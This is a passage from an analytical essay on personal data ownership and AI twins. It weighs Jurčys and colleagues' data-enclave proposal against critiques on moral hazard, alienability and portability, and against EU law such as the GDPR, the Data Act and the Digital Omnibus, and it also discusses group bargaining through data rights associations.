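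Cofone considers a third problem, moral hazard, fatal. It arises when someone can take risks while another person bears the harm. Once a company has bought a person's data, it pays for any security measures, while the person gets most of the benefit, so the company spends too little on security. The company also keeps the profit from each new use of the data, while the person bears the risk, so it uses the data too much. Even if a well-informed seller asked for a higher price to cover these risks, the company would have no reason to be careful after paying, and the seller usually couldn't check what it did.

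The enclave is a strong reply here, because an app can analyse the data without its maker receiving a copy, so no buyer can be careless with it later. The reply fails once the owner sells or shares a copy, which Prifina expects some owners to do. The data licences that Jurčys, Donewald and colleagues proposed in 2020 could set conditions on later use, but the owner would still struggle to find out whether a company had broken them. An enclave's owner would benefit from Cofone's proposals, which would keep consent requirements, limit companies to the purposes for which they collected the data, and let people sue for privacy harms even when a company had followed the rules.

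Solove repeats the objection he made with Hartzog, that companies would get people to sign away their property rights. He adds that people might then have less protection than they do now. Where privacy laws give people the right to delete their data or withdraw consent, companies can't make them bargain those rights away, but a company that had bought the data might claim it didn't have to honor those rights.

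The best answer is to add property to the existing rights rather than replace them. Grimmelmann and Mulligan say their system could operate alongside laws as strong as the GDPR. A person could then sell a copy of her sleep records and still require the buyer to delete it later. Solove compares such restrictions to the limits on how owners can alter historic buildings. He thinks the law would need so many that ownership would be the wrong starting point. His view seems right for data that companies hold, but less so for the copy in an enclave, where ownership mainly serves to stop others from deleting the data or locking the owner out.

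### Whether an owner could sell

The works by Jurčys and his co-authors differ on whether owners should be able to sell. In 2021, Jurčys and colleagues argued that user-held data qualifies as an asset partly because it "can be freely alienated", meaning its owner can transfer it to someone else. In 2025, Fenwick and colleagues called for an "inalienable fundamental right". Like the 2021 abstract, the AI twin article lists three conditions for ownership, but it replaces alienability with exclusive control.

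The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the inalienable right in the 2025 article is to data portability rather than to the data itself. The law could let people sell copies of their data but forbid contracts that give up their right to obtain and move it. American copyright law similarly lets authors sell their copyrights but usually lets them cancel the sale after 35 years, and no contract can take that right away. Combining the two is even easier with data, because people can sell one copy and keep another.

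The authors' reasons are harder to reconcile. Fenwick and colleagues call data a unique economic asset but also say it is inseparable from who people are. If data is part of the person, selling it resembles selling an organ, which Cofone uses as an example of something the law forbids. If it is an ordinary asset, owners could sell it outright or use it as collateral for a loan, and their creditors might be able to claim it.

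The choice matters most for a twin that has reached emulation. Whoever bought the lecturer's twin would get a system that can answer his email and make agreements in his name. Jurčys and colleagues compare a twin to an arm or a face but also value it as an economic resource, and they don't say whether its owner could sell it. The 2020 licences suggest a better arrangement than sale. The lecturer could let his university use the twin for one course, but not to answer his email, and withdraw it when the course ended.

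## Whether individual ownership would limit large AI developers

Jurčys and his co-authors expect ownership to do more than protect an enclave. In the AI twin article, Jurčys and colleagues conclude that clear rights would reduce technology companies' dominance over personal data and promote equality. Combined with the 2025 article on portability, their argument has four steps:

1. A few companies control most personal data.
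2. The law leaves it unclear who has which rights in that data. Smaller rivals therefore can't get it lawfully and reliably, and the large companies stay ahead.
3. If people owned their data and could move it freely, they could take it to those rivals.
4. Companies that wanted the data would then have to come to the person and ask.

Jurčys's claim is about access to data and bargaining power, and he doesn't claim that ownership would let the public control how AI develops. In the LRT interview, he asked how much control people have over that development and whether they should constrain it, but he didn't answer either question. He said that companies had already amassed enormous amounts of data, and he hoped there was still time to give people "at least some ability to control their own data".

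### Whether unclear rights are the problem

Jurčys and colleagues call the second step a "legal market failure". A market failure occurs when a market, left alone, uses resources badly. In this case, they argue, lawmakers have written elaborate rules for hardware, software and the internet but treated the data itself as an afterthought. A few companies control the supply of data, and outsiders can't get what they need to compete.

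Data can plausibly protect a large company from competition. Suppose a start-up wants to build a better sleep coach than the one a watchmaker offers. The watchmaker has ten years of a customer's readings and the start-up has none, so the start-up gives worse advice and the customer stays with the watchmaker. Unclear rights are not the main cause, because the watchmaker would control the readings on its servers however clear the law was. A clear rule that the company owned them would make the problem worse. The start-up needs a rule that makes the watchmaker hand over the readings when the customer asks, so portability matters more than ownership for competition.

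### Getting the data out

Fenwick and colleagues make many criticisms of data portability in Europe. The term has no settled definition, and each law covers different data. The GDPR generally doesn't require companies to keep their systems compatible, so one service may be unable to use a file from another. Fenwick and colleagues call this "Portability Impossibility". Exercising the right to portability is also slow, manual work.

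They describe a stronger right in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. Companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" must give users free, continuous, real-time access to their data, including data that the users' activity generates. Gatekeepers that don't comply risk fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. But an AI developer that the Commission hasn't designated has no such duty, however many people use its assistant.

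The authors' broadest complaint is that portability mostly serves companies, because it moves data from one service to another. This slightly understates what the GDPR provides, since it also gives people the right to a copy of their own data, which someone filling an enclave would rely on.

Their account of the law stops in September 2024, and the law has since improved in some respects. The Data Act has applied since September 2025, so a smartwatch owner can now demand the watch's readings free of charge and, where technically feasible, in real time. Enforcement is newer; Germany's parliament had adopted its implementing law by April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The European Health Data Space regulation, which gives patients access to their electronic health records, entered into force in March 2025, but its main patient rights aren't due to apply until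 2029.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, could undo part of this progress. It is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament should settle its own in February, after which the two sides can negotiate.

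The dispute over device data is about trade secrets. Under the proposal, manufacturers could more easily refuse a request for data if sharing it might expose trade secrets to companies linked to countries with weak legal protection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. In comments published by the Council of the EU, the Czech government objected that a draft applied the exemptions so widely that it undermined the Data Act's main principles. Business groups wanted to go further, and a June paper on the website of the Czech industry confederation, SPCR (2026), calls for excluding trade secrets from the Act altogether. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the data reforms risk concentrating control in the companies that hold the data. Parliament's negotiators seem more cautious, since their draft report adds provisions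 on overseeing the Data Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

On AI training, the member states' position is nearly the opposite of what Jurčys wants. Rudl reports that they would let companies train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that doesn't require consent, so people who didn't want their data used would have to object. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. Europeans would therefore keep their rights over much the same range of data.

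### The copies that stay behind

When someone moves their records to a rival or an enclave, the first company still has its copy. The property right that Jurčys and colleagues propose wouldn't cover that copy, since it applies only to what is in the enclave. A person can ask for deletion under the GDPR, but the right to deletion has exceptions, and most people would have to ask dozens of companies.

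Restricting sales wouldn't solve this either. In *Toward Associational Data Rights*, a policy brief from the American Institute for Family Studies, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) cite a report on two ways companies make money from data. Some sell or license it. Others, including Google and Meta, often keep it and use it to improve their own products and advertising. A rule requiring consent before a sale wouldn't cover the second practice, because no sale takes place.

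Data that a developer has already used for training is even harder to withdraw. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, argues for a right to delete the data an assistant uses to personalise its answers, but calls removing one person's data from bulk training sets "intractable". Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which builds portability tools, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Cochrane and colleagues similarly conclude that people can control data most easily when a company first collects it, before it becomes part of other products. Owning a later copy does not give people control at that stage.

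### Whether withholding data would slow training

Developers train base models on huge collections of material, much of it scraped from the public internet. A runner's heart rate readings are unlikely to be a large part of that material, so keeping them in an enclave would make little difference to a developer. Conversations with chatbots matter more. Cochrane and colleagues call them particularly rich training data because they give developers millions of examples of how people think and respond. They cite Stanford researchers who found that some large companies keep these conversations for training. If someone who owns an enclave also uses ChatGPT, the developer still gets those conversations, and Jurčys expects people to keep using generalist assistants.

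Suppose a developer trains on equal amounts of conversation from ten million people. If one person withdraws, the developer loses 0.00001 percent of the data, and other people have probably asked similar questions. Cochrane and colleagues say more generally that one person's data has very limited value, while a large group's is useful for prediction and training. Their reasoning is economic, though, and they don't report an experiment in which people were removed from a training set and the result measured.

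If a million of the ten million withdrew, the developer would lose a tenth of the data but perhaps much less than a tenth of its value, because the remaining data would contain most of the same information. The loss would be greater if the people who left knew things the others didn't. Lithuanian speakers or intensive care nurses might have more leverage than a much larger group of typical users, at least until the developer found another source.

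LinkedIn's experience in Europe is a rough test of what would happen if many people withheld their data from AI developers. For about a year, LinkedIn couldn't train on posts from members in most of Europe, but it kept training on everyone else's. Losing those posts may have made its models worse for European users, but the episode doesn't show by how much.

This weakens the bargaining power that ownership would give. An owner could refuse to sell, but a developer that needs a million conversations doesn't need any particular person's. It could buy from whoever would sell for the least, so each owner would have almost no influence over the price. The price would probably fall well below the $80 a month that people in Winegar and Sunstein's survey wanted for access to their data.

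### Who supplies the model

A person who owns all the records in their enclave could still depend on a large developer for every answer, because the most capable base models are too big to run on a phone.

By late 2026, the developers were already reaching people's data in another way, through personal agents. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, access users' accounts through the developers' own services.

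These products support much of Jurčys's diagnosis. He predicted in 2023 that companies selling general assistants would have to connect them to users' own data, and OpenAI now does this. He was also right that an assistant becomes more useful when it can combine information from different services. But he blamed the lack of such assistants on the separation of data between companies, and Dots can use data held by different companies once users connect their accounts, without anyone first having to recognise data as property.

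The fourth step of the argument has therefore come true, but in a way that does little to help the remedy. The developer has come to the person for permission, and the person has agreed to use the developer's service on the developer's terms. Someone who legally owned their email archive could connect it to Dots just as easily. In the LRT interview, Jurčys wanted the algorithm to come to the person and run on their own device. The important difference is where the agent runs and who can replace it.

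A better argument for the enclave is that it could make it easier to switch developers. Jurčys and colleagues say that a twin must be able to move between platforms, and that the technology underneath it will keep changing. If an enclave held a person's records and their history with the assistant, that person could use one developer's model this month and another's the next. Developers would have to compete on price, quality and privacy to keep the customer. This would give people bargaining power without requiring them to withhold training data from developers.

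Portability would also have limits. Customers who can keep their phone number can change companies more easily, but they still choose among the few companies that own networks. Similarly, if only a few developers have good models and all of them want to keep the questions people send, switching won't improve anyone's privacy. Developers may also reserve the best features for their own agents. Portability could even bring the largest developers more data if they have the best products, because people may use it to leave a small company's assistant for Dots.

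### Making it easier to leave

Riley proposes the more modest remedy of letting people download their data from an AI service or have it sent directly to another. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw no significant barrier to leaving one chatbot for another, but he expected one to develop as assistants learned more about their users. Someone who had discussed their health and work with an assistant for three years would have to start again with a rival.

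Riley defines personal data broadly. It includes what the user typed, the assistant's responses, records of the user's activity, and information from other sources that the service uses to personalise its answers. It excludes training data, model weights and data combined with other people's. Under his proposal, services would check each other's security and then exchange data reciprocally in an open format. Riley would start with conversation histories, which his organisation has already helped Inflection, an affiliated AI company, offer as downloads.

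This would be much easier to introduce than an enclave, since nobody would need to run a private cloud or settle who owns data. It also covers the assistant's side of the conversation, which an enclave filled with data from watches and shops would miss. But Riley says his principles mostly continue current practice, so they probably wouldn't change the balance of power very much. A user could leave Dots for Muse, and a large developer would still hold the data. Riley presents portability as a way to keep AI from controlling people, but it gives them only a customer's power to switch providers. He deliberately leaves model training out of his proposal.

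### Bargaining as a group

Cochrane and colleagues think individual rights are the wrong tool because people nearly always produce data together. In one of their examples, Joe sends his DNA to a testing company, which sells the information to a drug company. The drug company then advertises a diabetes treatment to Joe's relatives, who never agreed to this. If Joe owned his DNA data, he would have the right to sell it.

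They propose Data Rights Associations, which would negotiate with technology companies roughly as trade unions negotiate with employers. Families, churches, small businesses or other groups could form or join one. The law would oblige companies to bargain in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would resolve deadlocks. An association might demand royalties for training data or refuse to let companies use it for AI companions. Each association would owe its members duties of care and loyalty, and a regulator would certify it.

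This fits the economics of training better than individual ownership does, because a developer can ignore one person much more easily than a million. A union of nurses could withhold data that is hard to replace. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have already used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. Each driver had an individual right of access, but it was useful in a dispute that many of them shared.

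The proposal is untested, and people may not take part. From 2009, Facebook let users comment and vote on changes to its data policies, but so few did that it ended the scheme in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues reply that users could only accept or reject Facebook's options and knew far less than the company. A professional negotiator would help with both problems, but wouldn't settle what happens when one sibling's association accepts a deal that the other's rejects, since the same DNA reveals something about both. Associations would also have little power over data that developers have already used.

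Individual ownership is compatible with group bargaining. In a data trust, a trustee manages data for many people. Jurčys and colleagues think such trusts can work only if the people who contribute data own it first, and they point out in a footnote that even scholars who reject data ownership have proposed trusts. They may overstate the need for ownership, since people can authorise a representative to use their legal rights over data they don't own. But enclaves could make an association more effective, because its members could keep their records private until it had negotiated terms, then all release them under the same licence.

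### People without an enclave

Asked about the future of AI, Jurčys told LRT that the greatest threat was "a vast divide" between people who have digital tools and those left behind. He hopes people will experiment with the tools and work out what they are willing to give away.

Jurčys and colleagues say ownership would promote equality, but enclaves could widen the gap between rich and poor. Prifina's model requires people to pay for a private cloud account, and running a model at home requires a good device and some skill. Wealthier people could refuse offers for their records, while people short of money would have more reason to sell. Public funding could reduce this gap. A government could provide enclaves, much as Flanders has worked on data pods for its citizens, or a library could help people set one up.

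The divide would also affect bargaining. If only a small, well-off group withheld its data, developers could train on everyone else's, and their models might represent that group less well but be nearly as profitable. People who couldn't afford an enclave would keep using whichever assistant was free, on the developer's terms.
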